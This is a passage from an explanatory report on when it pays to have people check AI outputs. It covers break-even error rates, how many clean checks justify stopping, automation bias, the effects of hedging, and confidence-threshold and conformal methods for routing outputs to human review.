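The calculation so far treats the cost of a check as fixed, but an employer often can't see whether someone has checked an output and may have to pay for results instead. Suppose it pays a bonus for every correct final output. When 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong and checkers catch 80% of errors, a 6-minute check raises the chance of a correct output by 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth at least 75 minutes of pay to make the check worthwhile for the checker. When 1% are wrong, the bonus has to be worth at least 750 minutes of pay. The employer would also pay this bonus on nearly every output, because most are right without checking.

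*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected pay needed to keep people checking is at least some constant divided by the AI's error rate. More complex payment rules may slow the increase, but as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier concluded that a firm may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

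Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for finding them. If an employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, a bonus worth 150 minutes of pay makes a 6-minute check worthwhile for the worker, however rare real errors are. The expected cost is only 6 minutes of pay per output. But the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or workers will learn to look only for the planted ones.

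### How many clean checks justify stopping

An organisation can't use the break-even rule without an estimate of the error rate, and it has to check outputs to get one. Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of this would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

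upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the same formula for side effects in small medical trials. If *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 checks. Showing that the rate is below 0.125% takes about 2,400 clean checks, or 240 hours at 6 minutes each. Showing that it is below 6.25% takes only 47, or less than five hours.

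These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch 80%, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the rate is below about 1.25%, and showing that it is below 0.125% takes about 3,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs: when a study reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. Slower, more careful checks than usual make sense for a sample used to decide whether to stop checking.

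A good model can fail this test by chance. If its true error rate is 0.05%, well below the 0.125% limit, 2,400 careful checks still have a 70% chance of finding at least one error. If reviewers find exactly one error, they need about 3,800 checks in total to support the same limit. When a missed error is very expensive, an organisation may have to check outputs for a long time before it can show that the checking is no longer needed.

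Requiring 95% confidence means using an upper limit on the error rate, which is stricter than using the best estimate to minimize expected loss. One reason for caution is that trusting a model too much usually leads to larger losses than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per output, while someone who believes it is ten times the true value loses about 7 minutes.

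In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. The break-even rate was 4.5%, so checking could have stopped after about 67 error-free briefs, which would have been enough to show that the rate was lower. The briefs drew on only 20 sets of filings, though, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated ones would.

A clean sample is evidence only about the kind of work and the model version it came from. Deming's rule likewise assumes a stable process, and SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the process hasn't changed. Suppose an organisation stops routine checks but still samples 50 of every 1,000 outputs, and its checkers catch 80% of the errors in that sample. If the error rate jumps to 10%, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one error in the sample. If the rate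 rises only to 1%, the chance is 33%. Small samples can therefore reveal a sudden breakdown quickly but may take a long time to reveal a slow decline.

### Is 5% low enough?

Economics Online's *The Economics of AI Hallucinations and Error Costs* suggests that considerable human oversight will be needed until AI errors fall below a threshold, "say 5 percent", but gives no derivation for this number. If checks catch 80% of errors, 5% is the break-even rate only when a missed error loses 25 times as much time as a check takes, or 150 minutes for a 6-minute check. If a missed error loses 6,000 minutes, the break-even rate falls to 0.125%. The break-even rates in Deming's examples, 1% and 0.05%, are also well below 5%.

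The threshold can also be too low. In *GDPval* (2025), a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI tested its models and others, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt. If reviewers caught 80% of failures and a missed failure only meant that someone had to redo the task, the break-even failure rate would be about 34%. A 5% threshold would be right only if a missed failure led to about 45 hours of lost time.

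Economics Online notes that errors in retail or fast food might cost hundreds of dollars, while errors in pharmaceuticals or legal services could cost hundreds of thousands or millions. If a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, it pays for itself when the error rate is above 1.25% for $500 errors, but above only 0.00125%, or one in 80,000, for $500,000 errors.

The 5% also appears to be a model's overall error rate, but whether to check an output depends on the error rate among outputs that look like it. Model B is wrong 10% of the time, yet 85% of its outputs need no check if a missed error wastes 120 minutes. A model that is wrong only 4% of the time could still have a recognizable group of difficult outputs that need checking.

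### Where the rule breaks down

The break-even rule uses an average loss, and a few serious errors can account for most of it. In GDPval, experts rated the severity of GPT-5's failures in cases where its work had lost to a human expert's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. Suppose 3% of a model's errors each cause a loss of 6,000 minutes and the rest cause a loss of 60. The average loss is then about 238 minutes, three-quarters of it from the rare errors. The break-even rate is 3.1%, compared with 12.5% if every error caused only the 60-minute loss.

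Detection rates can also vary with severity. If checkers catch 80% of the minor errors but only 40% of the serious ones, the break-even rate rises from 3.1% to 5.1%, because checking prevents less of the damage. The better response is probably a different kind of check designed to find the serious errors. If a single error could bankrupt a firm or kill someone, it is wrong to average its harm with that of routine mistakes.

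Some people have to check no matter what the calculation shows. The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June. It requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper to review the paper carefully and ensure it contains no fabricated cases or other fabricated material. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, which took effect in June 2026, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". A court can impose sanctions if this is untrue. Neither rule makes an exception for tools with low error rates, so a lawyer can't skip checking a citation because 2,400 earlier ones were correct.

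The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, according to Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements. For the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

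Errors that share a cause make a sample of checks less informative. Suppose reviewers check 300 outputs in 30 groups of 10. The outputs in each group rely on the same source document, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The sample gives only about as much information as 55 independent checks, since 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) is about 55. Finding no errors would show that the rate is below about 5%, compared with about 1% for 300 independent checks. Reviewers can reduce this problem by choosing outputs that rely on different sources.

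Adding more AI models as checkers also helps less when their errors have shared causes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong about the same questions. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

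Models from different companies may also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the overlap for factual work, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. Still, an organisation that uses a second model to check the first should measure how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. A checker that is 90% accurate on its own could catch far fewer than 90% of those errors if it tends to get the same questions wrong.

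## How well people catch confident errors

The cost calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that a checker catches 80% of errors. In the experiments below, the share caught ranges from about 20% to 90%, depending on the task and on what the checker can see. It tends to fall as errors become rarer and can fall when people use AI to help them check.

### Why checking differs from doing the work

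Someone writing a memo usually knows when it is good enough to send, but someone checking it has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it might look like. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at Georgia Tech, describes this problem in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). She calls the time and mental energy spent judging AI output the "verification burden", a term she links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

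The memo in the earlier example has 40 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, so there is a 33% chance that it contains an error. After the checker confirms 20 claims, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the other 20 is wrong. After 35 claims, the chance is 5%. Each lookup reduces the risk a little, and the checker has to decide how much risk to accept.

People also start with a weaker grasp of text they did not write. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. People tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read, which is a problem when a model's false sentences are as easy to read as its true ones.

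The length of an output is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper about using AI in research, points out that a brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The work can also multiply with the number of readers. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), each reader who wants to verify a scientific argument has to reconstruct it again. If ten colleagues each spend six minutes checking the same output, they spend an hour in total.

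After an error is found, someone still has to correct it and check the correction. According to research that Feigh cites, people are less likely to fix an error when the fix takes more work. A check that finds nothing can feel unproductive, so people who use a reliable tool may gradually become less vigilant.

Checkers are also held responsible for work they did not fully control. In 1985 the cognitive engineer David Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind, in which automation takes over practical authority but the person remains responsible. One software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they read AI output line by line because of this accountability, and that AI had not eased the mental load. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that efficiency gains from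 AI in legal practice are matched by a greater need to check by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. He bases this on lawyers' duties to the court and does not measure how long the checking takes.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine industrial work leaves people with the monitoring and the exceptions. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies her observation to AI. The remaining work may be the hardest part of the job, and some people won't have the knowledge for it. According to Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, they may not know what a good output should look like, and they may not recognize when something has gone wrong.

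### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside automation complacency, in which people with a heavy workload monitor a system less carefully when they trust it most.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid, and others had none. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants without the aid monitored better.

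Confident errors can mislead readers in two ways. Someone who expects a model to flag doubtful claims may not check a claim that isn't flagged. Readers may also accept a wrong figure from the model even when they have a source document with the correct one.

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Feigh compares AI checking to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat is absent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect among people who label data for AI systems. As targets became rarer, they missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of the studies, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of items contained one.

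Adding more annotators reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in that one, because a majority vote reduces misses only when each person misses fewer than half of the targets. If three people each miss 40% of targets independently, a majority vote misses about 35%. If they each miss 55%, the vote misses about 57%. An organisation could instead follow up whenever any of the three raises a concern. Three people who each miss 55% of targets independently would all miss the same one only about 17% of the time, although this rule would also produce more false alarms.

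The prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a more accurate model. Suppose checkers catch 80% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, but only 40% when 1% are wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would miss 20 errors at the higher error rate and 6 at the lower one. A 90% drop in the model's errors would therefore reduce missed errors by only 70%. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed as an incentive for checkers might also weaken the prevalence effect, because they make errors less rare.

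The effect is probably strongest when people read a text looking for anything that seems wrong. Someone who looks up every figure in a table should find the wrong ones, however rare they are, unless boredom makes them skip some lookups.

### When AI helps with the checking

Shi and colleagues tested whether AI could help people judge difficult cases. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resembled AI oversight tasks, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The team chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the questions were harder than routine checking. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

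One form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. The other used Gemini to split a question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. The table compares groups with and without help. The accuracies for cases where the AI was right were calculated from other figures that the team published.

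| Group accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggested answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| **Smaller questions from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

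The overall figures barely change because the losses and gains nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. Groups without help would answer about 127 of those correctly, compared with 71 for groups that saw Sonnet's suggestions. On the other questions, groups that saw the suggestions would get about 48 more right. That gain matters much less than the loss to someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because Sonnet already answers those questions correctly.

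Raters without help answered the questions themselves and never saw the AI's answers, so these accuracies are not strictly detection rates. The results for unsafe plans are closer to a detection rate. Among detailed plans, groups recognized 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, but both forms of help made them better at recognizing safe plans.

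Offering alternatives rarely helped raters avoid a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which reply a person would prefer. They would have done better by choosing at random. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so presumably the features that led the model to rank an answer highly also appealed to people.

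Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a task to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the answers in advance. Raters mostly reviewed these answers instead of contributing their own.

The effect of help varied greatly by task. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions, made without web search, lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

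These comparisons are observational. The team ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that it assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The team also doesn't know whether raters searched the web. But the groups with help did worse on questions the AI got wrong and better on questions it got right, while less able raters would probably have done worse on both. The most natural explanation is that these groups relied on the AI's answers.

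Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict is a promising alternative. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Trust when nobody reveals the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn from experience which assistants to doubt, but only if someone tells them the right answers. In the first three experiments, psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then got advice on five of the questions, usually in a text conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information.

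Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Fifth question | Assistant had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
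| One the participant was unsure about, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants with feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no measurable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In the last two rows, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, so almost half of the participants without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been sure of after the assistant had already been wrong four times.

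Trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as an assistant proved itself. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as somewhat more error-prone than the always-right one but followed both assistants' advice equally often. People also trusted AI advisers more than human ones. In a fourth experiment, they followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

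The assistant's arguments made it more persuasive. In the third experiment, it persuaded 17% of participants when it gave a one-line answer with no reasons, compared with 42% in conversations. Participants' own knowledge protected them somewhat. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which was about questions they felt sure of, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it did not.

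The persuasion rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an assistant instructed to persuade is harder to resist than one that is merely mistaken, and because the students were not allowed to look anything up. The finding about feedback is still useful for offices, where workers seldom learn which of the outputs they accepted were wrong. An organisation that audits a sample of accepted outputs could tell the original checkers what they missed.

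### Checking in ordinary work

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that little research covers how people check AI output outside experiments. In their May 2025 survey of US adults, about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. In a different survey, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it (*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*). Both results can be true, since someone who checks some outputs may accept others without checking.

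Professional work can go out with AI errors in it. Deloitte Australia apologized in October 2025 after several turned up in an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government. A case like this can't show what share of errors people catch, because nobody knows how many the firm's staff caught beforehand or how many other reports they checked.

People can also say they check AI output without checking it well. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student consulted authoritative sources for data and citations but admitted to weak judgment about whether an answer was right.

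The annotator study comes closer to measuring how well working checkers perform, because the researchers knew where the targets were and could count how many the annotators missed. But labeling individual items is simpler than reviewing a legal memo. The two postgraduates who graded claims for HalluHard did work more like a professional review, though they spent more time on each claim than most offices would allow.

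### What readers can tell from an explanation

Many readers judge an answer by how it reads, without ever opening a source. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

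The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, so the models' default explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. On multiple-choice questions, readers also believed the models were right more often than they were.

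In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

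Wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they changed a model's answer, their new answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they replaced. A warning can alert people that an answer needs checking, but they need knowledge of the subject or a source to consult to correct it. The models tested are old, and newer ones may write explanations that are easier or harder to judge.

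The confidence an AI system expresses can also change how people judge their own work. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

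Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 because participants gave fewer near-certain estimates. But the group did not improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. Checkers who learned caution this way might be more willing to pass a doubtful case to a colleague, but they would not spot more errors. The experiment used images and tested people after the AI was gone, so it doesn't show how they would check a language model's text.

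### Whether hedges help

Hedging wrong answers can help people catch many more of them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI worker places it. The participants saw the AI's message but, in most conditions, not the board. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to messages about wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones.

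If half of the placements were wrong, people would accept 39 of every 50 wrong ones with the ordinary messages and 18 with the descriptions and hedges. But the researchers put the hedges on placements they knew were wrong, which no real product can do. When they instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55), participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

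Critics of constant hedging also worry that readers will stop noticing it. The respondents in Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to guidance to check results. But disliking a warning doesn't mean ignoring it, and participants in the hedging experiments did not ignore the hedges. The problem in the puzzle study was that people followed hedges that were in the wrong places.

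Those experiments were short, and readers may behave differently after months of unnecessary hedges. Jones and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Among participants who received feedback, an assistant's one-line answer persuaded 25% if the assistant had always been right before and 6% if it had always been wrong. People can therefore learn to disregard a signal with a bad record. They would probably learn to disregard unnecessary hedges too, but more slowly, because they would have to check the hedged answers to discover that most were right.

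Readers also differ substantially in how much uncertainty they perceive in the same phrase, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes. After reading "probably", one person might check the source while another might feel reassured. A product could avoid some of this inconsistency by telling readers directly which answers to check.

The benefit of hedging therefore depends more on which answers the assistant hedges than on how many. In the first section's invented example, a reader who checked only the 30 hedged answers could find 18 of the 24 errors. If the assistant had hedged 30 answers at random, the reader could expect to find only 8 errors with the same amount of checking.

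## Sorting outputs so that people check fewer of them

A hedge helps only if the reader notices it and acts on it. An organisation can instead let software use a confidence score to decide which outputs a person sees. This approach, called selective prediction, has four steps:

1. Score each output for how likely it is to be right, using any of the confidence signals described earlier.
2. Accept the outputs that score above a threshold.
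3. Send the rest to a person.
4. Have someone check a random sample of the accepted outputs, in case their error rate has changed since the organisation chose the threshold.

A higher threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted outputs, but it also lowers coverage, the share of outputs accepted without a human check. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate at each level of coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the error rate the selective risk. It amounts to the confident error rate among unchecked outputs.

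To draw the curve, an organisation needs a sample of outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. The table uses an invented sample of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The last column gives the highest true error rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 11.7% |
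| 0.6 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 12 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.97 | 250 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

If the organisation wants no more than 2% of accepted outputs to be wrong, the highest coverage it can reach in the sample is 70%, at a threshold of 0.8. People then check 300 outputs instead of 1,000, and those 300 contain 88 of the 100 errors.

However, the true error rate at the 0.8 threshold could be as high as 2.8%. To be 95% confident of staying under 2%, the organisation would have to use the 0.9 threshold and check 500 outputs. If a larger sample of 10,000 outputs showed the same error rates, the upper limit at 0.8 would fall to just under 2%, and the organisation could use that threshold and check fewer outputs.

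The finished work can still contain more than 2% errors, because reviewers miss some too. If they catch 80% of the 88 errors sent to them, about 18 get through. That is 5.9% of the reviewed outputs, compared with 1.7% of the accepted ones, and it brings the overall error rate to 3%. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the same relationship as

reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted outputs + (1 − coverage) × accuracy after human review

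The accuracy of human review may change with the threshold, because reviewers see a different mix of easy and hard cases at each threshold.

### How much checking a score saves

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would have to review 96 more audits in every 1,000.

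The target still allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and the result depends on an assumed accuracy for the human reviewers. The difference between the two agents is therefore more informative than the amount of review either one needed.

The choice of score can matter even more than the choice of agent. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight scores for the answers of one small open model. Nearly all the questions asked for a fact from a passage given to the model, and 81% of the answers were right. The best score came from a probe that read the model's internal activations. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, its score allowed 62% of answers through. Prompting the model to judge its answers in a separate call allowed only 0.5% through.

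The prompted judge was better calibrated than the probe, with a calibration error of 0.07 against 0.22. But it used only 13 distinct scores for 10,705 answers, so many right and wrong answers had the same score and no threshold could separate them. *Beveridge* (2026) reports a similar problem with general language models, which gave their maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. An organisation has to either accept or review all the answers that share a score.

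In other tests, self-checking worked better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. If up to 10% of accepted answers could be wrong, average token probability allowed 0.9% of answers to be accepted, while the model's verification of its own answers allowed 46.3%. Self-verification helped much less on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 39.5% were wrong.

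A threshold can also be too strict. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an image classifier for industrial surface defects that sent every case below 90% confidence to a person. In a test on 270 cases, it made two errors and sent 237 cases to review, including both errors. Reviewers would have checked about 118 cases per error, while accepting everything would have left an error rate of only 0.7%. Whether that much review is worthwhile depends on the break-even error rate. The 33 accepted cases contained no errors, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 89.4%.

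These tests all measured coverage and error on cases with known answers, not in daily use. An organisation rarely has known answers for new work, so once it stops checking accepted outputs, the random sample in step four is its main way to learn how many are wrong.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps the error rate under a limit on new outputs, not just on the sample. They don't require the confidence score to be calibrated, or even useful, though a useless score will leave most outputs for people to check. They mainly assume exchangeability, which means that if the sample and the new outputs are put together, every order is equally likely, as in a shuffled deck of cards.

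In a simple version, an organisation with a sample of *n* outputs uses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong outputs accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next output is wrong and gets accepted. With the sample of 1,000 and a limit of 2%, the formula allows up to 19 accepted errors. The 0.8 threshold passes with 12, and the 0.6 threshold fails with 40.

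This formula limits the share of *all* outputs that are both wrong and accepted. If coverage is 50%, a 2% limit allows up to 4% of the accepted outputs to be wrong. Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs is harder, because that rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Alves and Vermeersch mention another approach, which treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. In the example, the organisation would start at 0.97 and work down, stopping before the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds 2%. The thresholds 0.97 and 0.9 would pass and 0.8 would fail, so the organisation would use 0.9.

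Alves and Vermeersch, who used neither method, chose thresholds on one sample and measured the results on another. A target of 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on the held-out data, so the error rate was almost twice the intended 3%.

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when the mix of inputs changes, because it assumes that new outputs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Suppose 90% of accepted outputs are routine, with 1% of them wrong, and 10% are difficult, with 8% wrong, for an overall error rate of 1.7%. If difficult work grows to half of the accepted outputs, the rate rises to 4.5%, even though the model and the threshold are the same. A new model version can also invalidate the old threshold, because the same score may correspond to a different error rate.

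*Beveridge* shows that a fixed confidence threshold can fail badly on unfamiliar material, although its models did not use a conformal method. On four tests, 93% to 98% of the answers that one model gave with at least 80% confidence were right. On customer-support questions, which were outside its training, 98.8% of its answers reached 80% confidence, but only 88.3% of those were right. A system that sent reviewers only the answers below 80% confidence would have sent them 1.2% of the customer-support answers and missed the errors in the rest.

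Setting a separate threshold for each kind of work protects against changes in the mix of work. *RadAnnotate* (2026) did this for a system that labels findings in radiology reports. One category, for uncertain observations, did not reach acceptable accuracy at any threshold, so the system sends every report with such a label to a person. But separate thresholds don't help with a kind of work that was missing from the sample used to set them.

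### Adjusting thresholds as outputs arrive

Another way to deal with changing inputs is to keep adjusting the thresholds. The system in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) does this using several cheap checkers and an expensive source of ground truth, such as an expert. For each answer, the system picks one checker at random, favoring those that have been accurate and cheap so far. It combines the checker's score with the share of the model's other attempts at the same question that agree with the answer.

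The system then applies two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and checks the rest against the source of ground truth. It also checks a small random share of the answers it has accepted or rejected. Without these audits, people might never notice that a checker was accepting too many answers.

The system uses the results of these queries to adjust its thresholds. Suppose it should accept no more than 20% of wrong answers. When it learns that an answer was wrong, it raises the upper threshold by 0.8 units if it had accepted the answer and lowers it by 0.2 units if it had not. One rise cancels four falls, so the threshold settles where the system accepts one in five of the wrong answers. If the system audits only 5% of the answers it accepts, each audit counts 20 times as much, to make up for the accepted answers it didn't audit.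 The system adjusts the lower threshold in the same way to limit the share of right answers it rejects.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay within their limits plus a margin that shrinks as each checker handles more answers. The proof doesn't assume that the inputs stay the same, a major advantage over a fixed conformal threshold. But the guarantee covers the average over the whole stream, so months of good results could hide a bad week after a sudden change.

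In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and two small Qwen models served as the checkers. One cost 10% as much as asking for ground truth, and the other cost 20% as much. The limit for both kinds of error was 20%.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted with either checker alone | Right answers rejected | Ground truth asked | Cost, compared with always asking |
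|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 16% | 77%, 58% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Zebra Logic (puzzles) | 18% | 56%, 84% | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 20% | 40%, 33% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (algebra) | 14% | 48%, 26% | 11% | 15% | 26% |

The combined system met both limits on every task and cost less than either checker with its own adjustable thresholds. On MATH, it learned to use the cheaper checker 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% of the time on hard ones. It also met both limits when easy and hard problems alternated one by one. If a person supplied the ground truth and took 6 minutes per answer, checking 1,000 MATH answers would take about 1,170 minutes instead of 6,000.

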